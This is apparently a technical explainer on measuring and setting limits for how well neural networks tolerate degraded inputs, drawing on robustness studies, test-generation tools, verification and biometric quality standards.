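| Photographs per level | Observed accuracy needed | Limit, in pixels of blur |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96.0% | 1.4 |
| 400 | 93.0% | 2.3 |
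| 1,600 | 91.5% | 2.5 |
| No sampling error | 90.0% | 2.66 |

Going from 100 to 400 photographs extends the limit by almost one pixel, while the next 1,200 add only about 0.2 pixels. The same arithmetic applies to subgroups. If only 40 of the 400 photographs show black plastic, one mistake among them puts the lower bound at 87%. The photographs must also be independent, because 400 video frames of the same ten bottles contain much less information than photographs of 400 different items.

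A developer can get a tighter estimate by fitting one curve to all the levels together. Each photograph appears at every level, so the developer draws a new random sample of photographs, with repeats allowed, keeps all the levels of each one, and fits the curve again. After a few thousand rounds, the developer takes as the limit the value that 95% of the fitted limits exceed. Fauzan and Surya resampled their images 2,000 times to put intervals on their halfway points. Unlike the level-by-level check, this estimate depends on choosing the right shape for the curve.

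### Where to put the threshold

The point where the curve starts to bend may not be a reliable measure of the limit. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, tested this measure on small networks and five data sets. They added random noise to the inputs in steps of 0.01, up to the normal spread of each input. At each step they repeated the noise many times, found the error that 95% of the repeats stayed below, and divided it by the error without noise. They call these ratios, taken across all the steps, a robustness curve.

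To each curve they fitted a Gompertz function, an S-shape that rises differently on its two sides:

$$f(x) = d + (a - d)\,e^{-e^{-b(x - c)}}$$

Here *d* and *a* are the lowest and highest values, *b* sets the steepness and *c* is the point of fastest growth. The curves explained more than 99% of the variation in every case. Levene and Harris then compared two possible thresholds: the "knee", where the curve bends most sharply before its steepest part, and the noise level at which the error doubles.

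| Data set | Noise at the knee | Error at the knee, as a multiple of the original | Noise at which error doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths by year | 0.41 | 17.6 | 0.05 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.26 | 6.8 | 0.07 |
| Heart disease | 0.16 | 1.2 | Above 1 |
| Breast cancer | 0 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.19 | 2.8 | 0.15 |

The knee is a poor general rule. For cancer deaths, the error at the knee is 17.6 times the original, while for breast cancer the knee comes before any noise is added. Levene and Harris recommend it only for the three classification tasks and use the doubling point for the other two. A threshold based on what the job requires avoids this problem because it does not depend on the shape of the curve.

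Their results include another summary score that hides the limit. They rank the five data sets by an index that rescales each curve to run from 0 to 1 and then compares only the shapes. The cancer deaths data set ranks as the most robust, at 0.99 out of 1, although its error doubles with the least noise. The heart disease data set scores 0.28, although its error never doubles in the range tested. The cancer and flu results are the weakest evidence in the study because each data set has only 31 points, and the networks were trained and tested on the same points.

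### Image-quality scores as a common scale

Blur in pixels and compression in per cent have no common scale, which makes it hard to state one limit for both. A general image-quality score might provide one. Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *Data Quality Matters*, propose a four-step framework for finding a suitable score for driving systems:

1. Make pairs of original and altered images that show the same scene.
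2. Compute several quality scores for each pair.
3. Measure how the alteration affects the network.
4. Find the score that correlates best with that effect.

The study compressed 2,126 road images with JPEG at five settings and with a neural compression method. It also paired the originals with computer-rendered versions of the same scenes. LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to measure how different two images look, was the best of ten scores. Its correlation was −0.74 with the performance of an object detector and −0.87 with that of a network that labels every pixel. The signs are negative because a higher LPIPS means a larger difference. A correlation of −0.74 accounts for about 55% of the variation in performance, so the score predicts performance fairly well on average but is uncertain for any single image.

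Steinhauser and colleagues compared each result with the network's own output on the original image, not with human labels. This avoids labelling, but it measures change instead of correctness. If the network mistakes a bush for a car in the original and gets it right in the altered copy, the improvement counts as a loss.

Accuracy can also differ between types of damage at the same quality score. Lin and colleagues measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares an altered image with the original pixel by pixel. Mild blur and mild grey noise gave nearly the same ratio, about 42 decibels, but the network was right on 84.2% of the blurred X-rays and 89.1% of the noisy ones. When they pooled 18,560 altered images and sorted them into 25 groups by quality, average quality and accuracy were closely correlated. But they left contrast enhancement out of the pool, and a limit estimated from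 such a correlation holds only for a similar mixture of damage.

### Artificial and real damage

The most serious objection to sweeps is that artificial corruption may not affect networks the way real conditions do. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks that label every pixel of a road scene. They compared each network's score on artificially corrupted images with its score on photographs taken in real fog, snow, rain and darkness. The table shows how the two scores correlate across networks.

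| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are, on average, a reliable stand-in for real ones. The results for fog and brightness are much weaker, and artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The weak result for brightness is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, not darker.

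A limit measured with artificial degradation may not hold for real degradation, even if networks' scores on the two are perfectly correlated. Suppose three networks score 80%, 70% and 60% on artificial fog and 60%, 50% and 40% on real fog. The correlation is 1, so a buyer could use the artificial test to pick the best network. But a limit based on that test would be wrong, because each network's accuracy is 20 points lower on real fog.

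Direct comparisons of accuracy are more useful here. Lin and colleagues opened the original X-rays in two viewing programs and took screenshots, as a doctor might to send one to a colleague. They compared accuracy on these screenshots with accuracy on digitally shrunken X-rays of similar resolution. For the larger screenshots from one program, accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 86.7% for the shrunken images. For smaller screenshots, it was 82.8% with one program and 78.1% with the other, compared with 81.7% for the shrunken images. Shrinking the X-rays therefore roughly simulated the effect of taking screenshots, but it did not reproduce the difference between the two programs, which was as large as many steps in a sweep.

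A developer can run the same kind of check with real poor inputs. It is best to photograph the same items several times while turning the focus ring or dimming the lamps by known amounts. Pictures that happen to be poor, such as ones from a night shift, may also show different items, and that difference could be what lowers accuracy. If accuracy on the real pictures matches the profile at the same level, within sampling error, the developer can trust the rest of the profile more. If it is lower, the developer should set the limit from the real pictures.

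### A limit belongs to one version

Retraining can change a limit considerably. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues trained the same network design on CIFAR-10 with different shares of damaged training pictures, ten times for each. When one in five pixels of every test picture turned black or white, networks trained only on clean pictures were right about 25% of the time. With this noise in 10% to 20% of the training pictures, accuracy rose to about 91%. For strong blur, the same change raised accuracy from about 20% to more than 80%.

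Applying the first network's measured limit to the second would have meant rejecting thousands of usable pictures. An update could also shorten the working range, and the old limit would then let through pictures the new network can't handle, which is more dangerous. The experiment tested each network on the same kind and strength of damage it was trained on, so it does not show how the limits for other damage moved. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur was not enough to handle other types.

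Compressing a network to save memory may also change its limits. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters lost no accuracy under moderate blur with its weights stored as 16-bit numbers, but lost 3 percentage points with 4-bit numbers. The test used only 100 images, so the difference is three answers and could be due to chance. The selection also favoured images that models already got right, the same flaw as in Swingler's tests.

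Repeating a sweep for every new version takes little effort, because most of the work is in collecting and labelling the images, which the developer can reuse. Lin and colleagues' fracture detector took 6 to 8 milliseconds per X-ray on a consumer graphics card, so a sweep with 12 levels and 400 images would take less than 40 seconds. Larger models take longer. If the developer uses the results to choose between versions, the chosen version may have scored best partly by chance on those images, so the final measurement needs a second set that was not used in the choice.

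## Searching for limits when many conditions vary together

A single-property sweep keeps everything else fixed, but real inputs often get worse in several ways at once. In dim light, for example, many cameras keep the shutter open longer, so dark pictures also tend to have more motion blur.

### How two harmless conditions can combine

Suppose the network that sorts items on a conveyor belt relies on thin lettering, which differs from its background by 40 brightness levels. The network needs a difference of at least 8 to detect the lettering above the sensor noise. Blur halves the difference to 20, and dim light cuts it to a quarter, or 10, so the network can still detect the lettering under either condition alone. Together they reduce the difference to 5, which is too small for the network to detect. Sweeping blur and lighting separately would place both conditions inside the working range.

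Accuracy usually drops further when two kinds of damage occur together, even if they do not interact. To detect an interaction, a developer needs to know what accuracy to expect without one. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) calculates this by multiplying the accuracies under each condition alone. If a model is right 90% of the time under one condition and 80% under another, its expected accuracy under both is 72%, assuming the effects are independent.

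This rule counts some errors twice if the model also makes mistakes on undamaged inputs. A model with 80% accuracy on clean pictures and under each of two harmless conditions would have a predicted accuracy of 64% under both. Dividing by the clean accuracy $r_0$ corrects this:

$$r_{ab} = \frac{r_a\, r_b}{r_0}$$

If the sorting network is right on 97% of clear photographs, 95% of blurred ones and 94% of dim ones, the prediction for blurred and dim photographs is 92%. Suppose it scores 88% on 400 of them. Arif and colleagues use a χ² test to check whether chance could explain such differences:

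$$\chi^2 = \sum_{\sigma} \frac{(\hat r_\sigma - r_\sigma)^2}{r_\sigma (1 - r_\sigma)/N}$$

Here $r_\sigma$ is the predicted accuracy for a setting σ, $\hat r_\sigma$ is the measured accuracy and *N* is the number of photographs. This one setting contributes 8.7, and chance alone would give more than 3.8 only 5% of the time, so blur and darkness probably interact. (The test treats the prediction as exact, although it also comes from measurements.)

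Language models can have the same problem. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered the wording of prompts for Qwen3-8B. Some pairs of alterations lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than any alteration did alone. In rare cases, two alterations partly cancelled each other out.

### How quickly the settings multiply

Six properties at five levels each, counting "no damage" as a level, make 5⁶ = 15,625 settings. With 400 photographs per setting, a full test needs 6.25 million answers. At 7 milliseconds each, about the speed of the fracture detector in the previous section, that takes 12 hours, so a developer with a small network could test every setting. A model that needs two seconds per answer would take 145 days. Two more properties would multiply either time by 25.

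The order of the damage can also matter. Three properties at six levels each make 216 settings, but Arif and colleagues count 916 if each order is a separate test. Applying the damage in the camera's own order, as in a single-property sweep, avoids most of this increase.

When a system acts over a period of time, the timing of a change also matters. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a test of robot arms in simulation, changed conditions either before a task or during it. The model LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the place where it had to put an object changed beforehand, but in only 29.2% when the place changed midway. The pattern reversed for camera changes, with 6.3% success when they came beforehand and 60.8% when they came midway.

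### Covering every pair in 25 runs

A pairwise design is a set of tests in which every level of each property occurs at least once with every level of each other property. Six properties at five levels need only 25 runs. Number the levels from 0 to 4, let *a* and *b* each take the values 0 to 4, and set the six properties to

$$a,\quad b,\quad a+b,\quad a+2b,\quad a+3b,\quad a+4b,$$

keeping only the remainder after division by 5. For *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the levels are 1, 3, 4, 2, 0 and 3. Any two of the six levels are enough to work out *a* and *b*, so no pair of levels can occur in two different runs. Two properties have 25 pairs of levels, and there are 25 runs, so every pair occurs exactly once.

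The method comes from software testing, where it rests on the assumption that most failures need only a few conditions to coincide. It can miss failures that need three conditions. The six properties have 2,500 combinations of three levels, and the 25 runs cover 500 of them, so the runs have a four in five chance of missing a fault that needs one particular combination. They are more likely to catch the fault if it also occurs at worse levels, as faults from blur or darkness usually do.

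This design has another drawback for testing input quality. If level 0 means no damage, one of the 25 runs is completely clean and each of the others damages exactly five of the six properties. The network may fail in nearly all of the runs, and the developer would not learn which pair of properties caused the failures. Damaging only one or two properties at a time can be more informative. This takes 265 runs, of which one is clean, 24 have a single kind of damage and 240 have two.

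### Predicting the larger combinations

TestifAI runs every test with one or two kinds of input damage and trains a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on the results. The random forest then estimates accuracy for combinations of three or four kinds. Across five image and language tasks, the error in estimated average accuracy was below 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer answers from the model under test.

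Predictions that are accurate on average can still miss a bad combination. If a failure appears only when three conditions occur together, and the smaller tests show no sign of it, the random forest has no data from which to predict it. A developer should therefore test some of the larger combinations directly, especially those likely to occur in use.

*SpaceDG* (2026) chooses combinations that imitate real situations. Each of its six mixtures, such as motion blur with defocus, has one main kind of damage at full strength and others at a milder level. The base model's accuracy averaged 37.0% across the mixtures.

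In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) look for combinations that do a lot of harm while changing the input little. They tested an image classifier on all 1,296 combinations of noise, blur, brightness and pixelation at six levels each. They discarded any combination if another was better on one of these two counts and no worse on the other. This left 27 combinations, of which 18 involved more than one kind of damage and six involved three or four. A different measure of how much the images had changed also left 27, but 16 of them involved three or four kinds.

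Their search tool found all such combinations up to 2.15 times faster than the other methods that also found them all. But it still had to try between 36% and 89% of the 1,296 combinations, depending on the task and the measure, so finding every important combination can take nearly as many tests as trying them all.

### Spending tests near the boundary

A developer who only needs to know where accuracy drops below 90% can skip most settings where accuracy is clearly above or below that level. Adaptive sampling uses the results so far to choose the next test.

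Suppose the developer wants to find the limit for blur at each of 21 levels of darkness, and there are 21 levels of blur. Testing every combination would take 441 tests. The developer can instead start at the middle level of blur, move to the worse half if the network passes or the milder half if it fails, and repeat. This takes at most five tests for each level of darkness, or 105 in all. When more properties vary, the developer can fit a model such as a random forest to the results, then test the settings where it predicts an accuracy close to 90%.

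Halving the range of blur works only if more blur never improves accuracy. It can also fail by chance. With 400 photographs, a setting with a true accuracy of 91.5% has about a one in eight chance of scoring below 90%, and one such result sends every later test to the wrong half of the range. Repeating tests that score close to 90% and refitting the whole boundary after each round is safer.

Concentrating tests also leaves other regions unexplored. Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) raise this point in *DeepHyperion* about NSGAII-DT, an earlier tool that uses decision trees to find critical driving scenarios and then generates more like them. Reserving part of the budget for random settings reduces the risk of missing a separate area of failure.

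### Pairs on either side of the boundary

The methods so far measure average accuracy at a setting. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, instead look for individual pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it does not. Their tool, DeepJanus, works on a description of the input instead of its pixels. A handwritten digit becomes a set of curves, and a road becomes a line through a few control points. The search has five steps:

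1. Start with inputs that the system handles correctly. Copy each one and slightly alter one of the two copies to make a pair.
2. Run the system on both members and measure how far each is from failure. For a digit, this margin is the confidence in the right answer minus the highest confidence in any wrong one. For a car, it is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the centre.
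3. Multiply the two margins. A smaller product is better, and a negative one means that exactly one member has failed. Margins of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.30, while 0.6 and −0.1 give a negative product, so that pair lies across the boundary.
4. Save pairs that cross the boundary. If a new pair is very similar to a saved one, keep whichever has members closer together.
5. Alter the most promising pairs again, favouring those unlike the saved ones, and replace some of the worst with new pairs made from the starting inputs.

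Riccio and Tonella compared a good and a poor version of each of two systems, one that classifies digits and one that drives a car. They asked people to read the misclassified digits, and checked the roads on which the car left its lane against American guidelines on how sharp a bend may be.

| System | Failing inputs checked | Valid inputs among them |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 99.1% accurate | 90 | 69 |
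| Digit classifier, 84.3% accurate | 90 | 82 |
| Driving system trained on 30 varied roads | 142 | 1 |
| Driving system trained on one winding road | 229 | 56 |

Almost all of the good driving system's failures were on roads that should not be built. The good digit classifier did less well, since people could still read 77% of the digits it got wrong. But their average confidence in their answers was 0.46 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.52 for the poor classifier's digits.

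DeepJanus altered shapes, but a developer could apply the same search to input quality by varying blur, darkness and noise instead of control points. Each pair would then be two copies of the same photograph, one slightly more damaged than the other. The developer could judge whether a person would still recognise the object in the copy the system got wrong.

### Maps of where failures occur

A list of pairs does not show what the failures have in common, so DeepHyperion arranges inputs on a grid whose axes are properties people can interpret, such as a digit's boldness and slant. Each cell holds whichever input with its properties comes closest to failure or fails most clearly. The tool picks a filled cell at random, alters its input slightly and measures the new input's properties. It saves the new input if the matching cell is empty or holds a less serious case.

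To choose the axes, Zohdinasab and colleagues rated 630 digits by eye and looked for formulas that agreed with their ratings. The number of light pixels correlated with boldness at 0.67. The best formula for smoothness reached only 0.05, so they dropped that axis.

In an hour of testing a digit classifier, DeepHyperion found between 1,163 and 7,292 failures on average, depending on the map's axes, while DeepJanus found 43. These counts overstate DeepHyperion's advantage because DeepJanus deliberately discards similar pairs. But DeepHyperion's failures also filled more cells of the map and were more widely spread.

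For each cell, the researchers also calculated the share of generated inputs that failed. Thin, left-leaning digits were very likely to cause errors. For a driving system, a map of the number of bends against the sharpness of the tightest bend had no clear danger area. Clear danger areas appeared only on maps that included the car's behaviour, such as how close it drove to the edge of the lane. Those maps are less informative, because a car near the edge has nearly failed already. The shares come from inputs that the search generated, so they do not predict how often the system would fail in ordinary use.

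Both tools need a description of the input that a program can alter, and *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that building one takes considerable expertise, especially for complex inputs. Many newer tools instead use an image generator and alter the list of numbers from which it makes each picture. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) describes one of these, Mimicry, which blends the numbers for two classes until the classifier's confidence is evenly balanced between them. According to *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026), Mimicry finds boundary inputs better than DeepJanus but changes many features at once, which makes the cause of a failure hard to identify. That paper's tool, Detect, changes one feature at a time. These generators are more useful for exploring content than input quality, because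 one trained on sharp photographs will mostly produce sharp photographs. Developers can already add blur and darkness to images with simple code.

### Proving a limit for a whole range

A search cannot rule out failures at untested settings, but for small networks formal verification can, by calculating with ranges of values instead of single values.

The unit that detects edges computes 2 × (left pixel − right pixel) − 0.3. If noise can put the left pixel anywhere from 0.75 to 0.85 and the right one anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, the difference is between 0.5 and 0.7, and the output is between 0.7 and 1.1. This holds for every combination of the two values. A verifier repeats this calculation through all the layers. If the final range meets the requirement, this proves that the network meets it for every combination of inputs in the starting ranges.

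However, the ranges can become too wide. If a change in lighting adds the same amount to both pixels, their difference stays the same, but a calculation that treats the pixels separately still allows for one rising while the other falls. The extra width builds up from layer to layer. If the final range is too wide to settle the question, the verifier returns "unknown", even though the network may be safe. Slower verifiers can decide the question exactly, given enough time.

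In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) verified networks that rebuild small pictures from a noisy radio signal. They tested three sizes, with 7,700, 29,100 and 143,400 parameters, at signal-to-noise ratios from 10 to 30 dB. The receiver could also misjudge the signal's phase by up to 10 degrees, which rotates every value in the signal by the same angle. For each picture, the verifier calculated an upper limit on the average pixel error, on a scale from 0 to 1.

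With ordinary training, the limit for the largest network was above 1 at every noise level, so it was useless. Le and colleagues then retrained the network to react less strongly to small changes in its input. The limit fell to 0.85 at 10 dB and 0.08 at 30 dB, but picture quality got somewhat worse. They also gave the verifier the shared rotation directly, instead of a separate range for each value. At the largest phase error, they asked the verifier 350 times whether the error would stay below a given threshold. It proved this in 192 cases, compared with 19 when it treated the values separately. The other 158 cases remained unknown, even though the thresholds were generous, at 0.25 to 0.40. The same approach could help with darkness, where one factor similarly dims every pixel.

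They also sent pictures over a real radio link 300 times. The largest error was 0.082, within the proved limit of 0.128.

Each proof covers one picture and one range of noise, and that range may leave out more than it seems to. Le and colleagues give the example of a range that extends three standard deviations in each direction, which includes 99.7% of the noise in any one value. But the largest network receives 512 values, and the chance that all fall inside the range is about 0.9973⁵¹², or 25%. The proof does not cover the other 75% of cases, though the network may still do well in them.

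Current verifiers can handle networks with millions of parameters, according to Le and colleagues. Qwen2-VL-2B has two billion, about 14,000 times as many as the largest network they tested. Networks that use attention, as most language models do, also need verification methods beyond those in the study. Developers still have to rely on tests for large models.

### How many tests high reliability takes

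Suppose a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 400 such tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer needs about 4.7 million tests in total, with no other failures.

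*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares such rates with the targets in safety standards. Aviation standards range from about one failure in a thousand hours for less critical systems to one in a billion for the most critical. A network that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. If every wrong answer counts as a failure, it needs an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet even the thousand-hour target. By the rule above, demonstrating this takes 108 million images without an error, or 3,000 hours of operation. Demonstrating the billion-hour target would take more than 300,000 years. Neighbouring video frames are not independent, so the times needed are even longer.

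The network may not have to reach these rates alone. Lohn points out that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts, for example by adding an independent backup or a person who can step in. This works only if the parts fail independently, and two cameras in the same fog may fail together.

The bound of 3/*n* holds only if the tests are a random sample of the conditions in which the system will be used. Suppose a system passes 3,000 tests in clear weather, which puts its failure rate there below 0.1%. If 1% of its use is in fog and it always fails in fog, its overall failure rate could be as high as 1.1%, eleven times the bound. A representative sample of 3,000 would include about 30 tests in fog. Even if the system passed all of them, its failure rate in fog could still be nearly 10%.

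Tests from a pairwise design or a boundary search do not count towards *n* either, because the developer chose them to cover combinations or provoke failures. They can reveal which conditions are dangerous. To calculate an expected failure rate, the developer also has to estimate what share of use each condition accounts for, multiply that share by the failure rate measured under that condition, and add up the results.

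## Setting the required quality and writing it down

A degradation profile gives a limit only after someone sets the required performance. For the network that sorts items on a conveyor belt, the limit of about 2.3 pixels of blur depended on a required accuracy of 90%, a figure chosen only for the example. A developer can base the requirement on how well people do with the same pictures, on the consequences of errors, or on how well the network performs with clean inputs.

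### What people can still recognise

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) base the requirement on human decisions. They argue that if a change to a picture does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's. They ran an experiment on recognising cars to express this requirement in numbers.

They needed one scale for many kinds of damage, because the same setting can affect two pictures differently. Brightening a dark photograph may reveal a car, while brightening a pale one may hide it. They built the scale on visual information fidelity (VIF), a score that compares an altered picture with the original and agrees well with people's opinions of quality. The score is 1 if the altered picture is as good as the original, approaches 0 as the damage increases, and exceeds 1 if the alteration improves the picture. Visual change is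 then

$$\Delta_v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or VIF} > 1 \\ 1 - \mathrm{VIF} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A visual change of 0.84 therefore means a fidelity score of only 0.16.

Hu and colleagues chose the kinds of damage by comparing 50 image alterations from two software collections against a checklist of hazards for computer vision. Forty-five matched a hazard, and 31 of those could vary continuously. They kept eight, each matching a different hazard.

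About 2,000 people, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose "car" or "not car". Each kind of damage had 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures, and five people judged every picture, giving 80,000 judgements in total. The researchers grouped the altered pictures by degree of visual change and looked for two points. At the first, accuracy fell significantly below that on the originals. At the second, people's answers differed from those on the originals significantly more often than they did for barely altered pictures. Each point marks the upper end of a human-tolerated range.

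| Damage | ImageNet, correctness | ImageNet, unchanged answer | CIFAR-10, correctness | CIFAR-10, unchanged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | not tested | not tested |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Shifted colour values | 0.82 | 0.67 | not tested | not tested |
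| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | not tested | not tested |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the article's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead.)

For frost on ImageNet, the resulting requirements are:

- **Correctness:** on pictures with a visual change of up to 0.84, the network must be at least as accurate as on the originals.
- **Unchanged prediction:** on pictures with a visual change of up to 0.91, the network must keep its original answer at least as often as it does on barely altered pictures. Checking this needs no labels.

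The limits apply only to pictures like those in the experiment. CIFAR-10 pictures, for example, are tiny and look blurred even when undamaged, and people tolerated much less frost on them.

None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Accuracy fell short by at most about half a percentage point on ImageNet and at most 8 points on CIFAR-10. The test was nearly impossible to pass. ResNet50 was right on 99.5% of clean pictures and 99.1% of noisy ones, and the difference had a standard error of 0.61 points. To show with 95% confidence that its accuracy had not fallen at all, ResNet50 would have had to score about one point higher on noisy pictures than on clean ones, or 100.5%. A usable requirement has to allow a small drop, and ResNet50 would have met one that allowed a drop of two points.

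The correctness requirement also averages accuracy over the whole range, which can hide a large drop near 0.84. A developer should therefore check accuracy at the limit itself.

### Should a machine tolerate whatever a person tolerates?

If people can recognise a car through frost, the picture still contains enough information, so a network that fails has room to improve. This makes human performance a good target for development.

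But the human limit doesn't show what a particular network can do now. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) found that no network it tested fully matched people across the whole range of damage, though a few did slightly better at specific levels. A developer who put the human limit in a user manual would encourage users to rely on the network where it might fail.

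The human limit also depends on the experiment's viewing time and number of participants. A radiologist can study an X-ray for far longer than 200 milliseconds. With fewer participants, a drop in accuracy must be larger to be statistically significant, so a smaller experiment would tend to find a wider human-tolerated range and lead to a stricter requirement for the network.

People and networks can also respond to the same change in opposite ways. Visual change is defined as zero when image quality improves, because the improvement does not make recognition harder for people. But in the scaphoid study, strong contrast enhancement made the network miss far more fractures. If a developer had screened those X-rays by visual change, the enhanced ones might have passed as undamaged.

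Some tasks, such as rebuilding a picture from a noisy radio signal, have no human standard. Even where people can do the task, a camera in use supplies only the damaged picture, and measuring visual change also requires the original. The developer therefore has to express the limit as something measurable from the damaged picture alone, such as the width of the blur.

### What each error costs

A cost-based limit compares the cost of a wrong answer, $c_w$, with the cost of setting the input aside, $c_r$. If the network's accuracy at a given level of damage is *a*, using its answer costs $(1-a)\,c_w$ on average. This is cheaper than setting the input aside when

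$$a > 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_w}$$

Suppose a wrongly sorted item costs 20 cents in spoiled material, and sorting it by hand costs 2 cents, including the cost of the hand sorters' own mistakes. The required accuracy is then 1 − 2/20, or 90%. If hand sorting costs 4 cents, the required accuracy falls to 80%, and the limit on the sorting network's fitted curve rises from 2.66 to 3.3 pixels of blur, before any allowance for sampling error. If hand sorting costs half a cent, the required accuracy is 97.5%. The network reaches only 97% on sharp pictures, so the company should sort everything by hand.

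When some errors are worse than others, accuracy alone isn't enough to set the limit. The fracture detector made 150 errors under the strongest JPEG compression and 147 under the strongest contrast enhancement, but more of the enhancement errors were missed fractures. If a missed fracture counts as ten false alarms, the compression errors are equivalent to 384 false alarms and the enhancement errors to 1,371.

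These totals come from a test set in which 46% of the X-rays showed a fracture. If only 5% of a hospital's X-rays do, the same error rates give 4.4 missed fractures and 341 false alarms per 1,000 X-rays under compression, and 23.1 missed fractures and 30 false alarms under enhancement. The totals become 385 and 261, so compression is now worse. A cost-based limit therefore needs an estimate of how common each kind of case is in use, as well as the cost of each type of error.

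Setting inputs aside may also burden some people more than others. *Quality-Based Conditional Processing in Multi-Biometrics* (2022) points out that rejecting poor samples inconveniences people who have to try again, and can make a system unusable for people whose samples are never consistently good enough. Averaging the burden over all rejections would hide this difference. A developer can count repeated rejections of the same person separately and offer another way to complete the task.

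### Performance on clean inputs

A developer who cannot estimate costs can set the limit relative to the network's own performance on clean inputs. For noise, Levene and Harris set the limit where the error rate doubles. The sorting network has a 3% error rate on sharp pictures, so its limit would be the blur at which the rate reaches 6%, about 2.1 pixels on the fitted curve.

The rule is easy to apply but favours poor networks. A network with 15% errors on sharp pictures could make 30% errors and still be inside its working range. Hu and colleagues' correctness requirement has the same weakness, because it uses people to set the range of damage but uses the network's own accuracy on clean pictures to set the required accuracy. In their three-picture example, ResNet50 meets the requirement with an accuracy of only one third both before and after the pictures are changed.

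Performance on clean inputs is more useful for comparing versions, because a larger drop from it than in the previous version shows that an update has made the network more sensitive to damage. The consequences of wrong answers are a better basis for deciding which inputs to accept, whenever the developer can estimate them.

### How biometrics scores a sample

Systems that recognise people by face or fingerprint have long had to decide which samples to accept. *Quality Measures in Biometric Systems*, a 2021 survey of the field, distinguishes three meanings of quality. Character is a property of the source, such as scarring on a fingertip. Fidelity is how closely the sample matches the source, and utility is how much the sample is likely to contribute to correct recognition. ISO/IEC 29794, the international standard on biometric sample quality, makes the same distinction.

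Most working systems measure utility. They give each sample a single number, and a higher number should mean fewer recognition errors. A sharp photograph of a face in profile can have high fidelity but low utility, because the system has trouble matching it to a frontal one.

To test such a score, researchers plot an error-versus-discard curve, which shows how the error rate changes as the system discards more of the lowest-quality comparisons. *Considerations on the Evaluation of Biometric Quality Assessment Algorithms* (2023) traces the method to Grother and Tabassi of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also uses it to test face-quality software.

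Suppose a face recognition system compares 1,000 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same person, and wrongly rejects 40, an error rate of 4%. A pair's quality score is the lower of its two photographs' scores. Discarding the 100 lowest-scoring pairs removes 25 of the errors, which leaves 15 in 900, or 1.7%. A perfect quality measure would remove all 40 errors by discarding 4% of the pairs, while a useless one would leave the error rate near 4% however many pairs were discarded. The curve of error rate against the share of pairs discarded is unreliable at its far end, because with ten pairs left a single error makes the rate 10%.

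This resembles the risk-coverage curve for selective prediction, except that it ranks inputs by a quality score instead of the model's confidence. The developer can therefore apply the threshold before the model runs, and confidently wrong answers do not affect the ranking.

The curve also shows what share of pictures a limit would discard. A degradation profile gives the sorting network's accuracy at 2.3 pixels of blur, but not the share of pictures blurrier than that. The company can sort those items by hand if the share is 2%, but probably needs a better camera if it is 30%. A labelled sample of ordinary pictures from the belt would give both the share discarded and the remaining error at each possible limit.

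The result depends on what counts as an error. *A Quantitative Method for Shoulder Presentation Evaluation in Biometric Identity Documents* (2025) adapts the curve to rules about posture in identity photographs. It counts an error when the software disagrees with people about whether a photograph follows the rules. The method needs no recognition system. It is a reasonable test of software that enforces the rules, but it does not measure how well a recognition system would handle the photographs that pass.

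### How chemistry states a model's limits

Chemists use models called QSARs to predict properties of a substance, such as toxicity, from its molecular structure. In 2004 the member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy nations, agreed on five principles for judging QSARs used by regulators. One principle is that a model should have "a defined domain of applicability", meaning the range of substances for which its predictions are reliable.

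A simple domain consists of a range for each property. If the training molecules had weights between 100 and 500, a molecule with a weight of 700 falls outside. Ranges can miss unusual combinations, such as an ordinary weight with an ordinary solubility that no training molecule of that weight had. Chemists therefore also use distances from the training data, including one called leverage that is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance.

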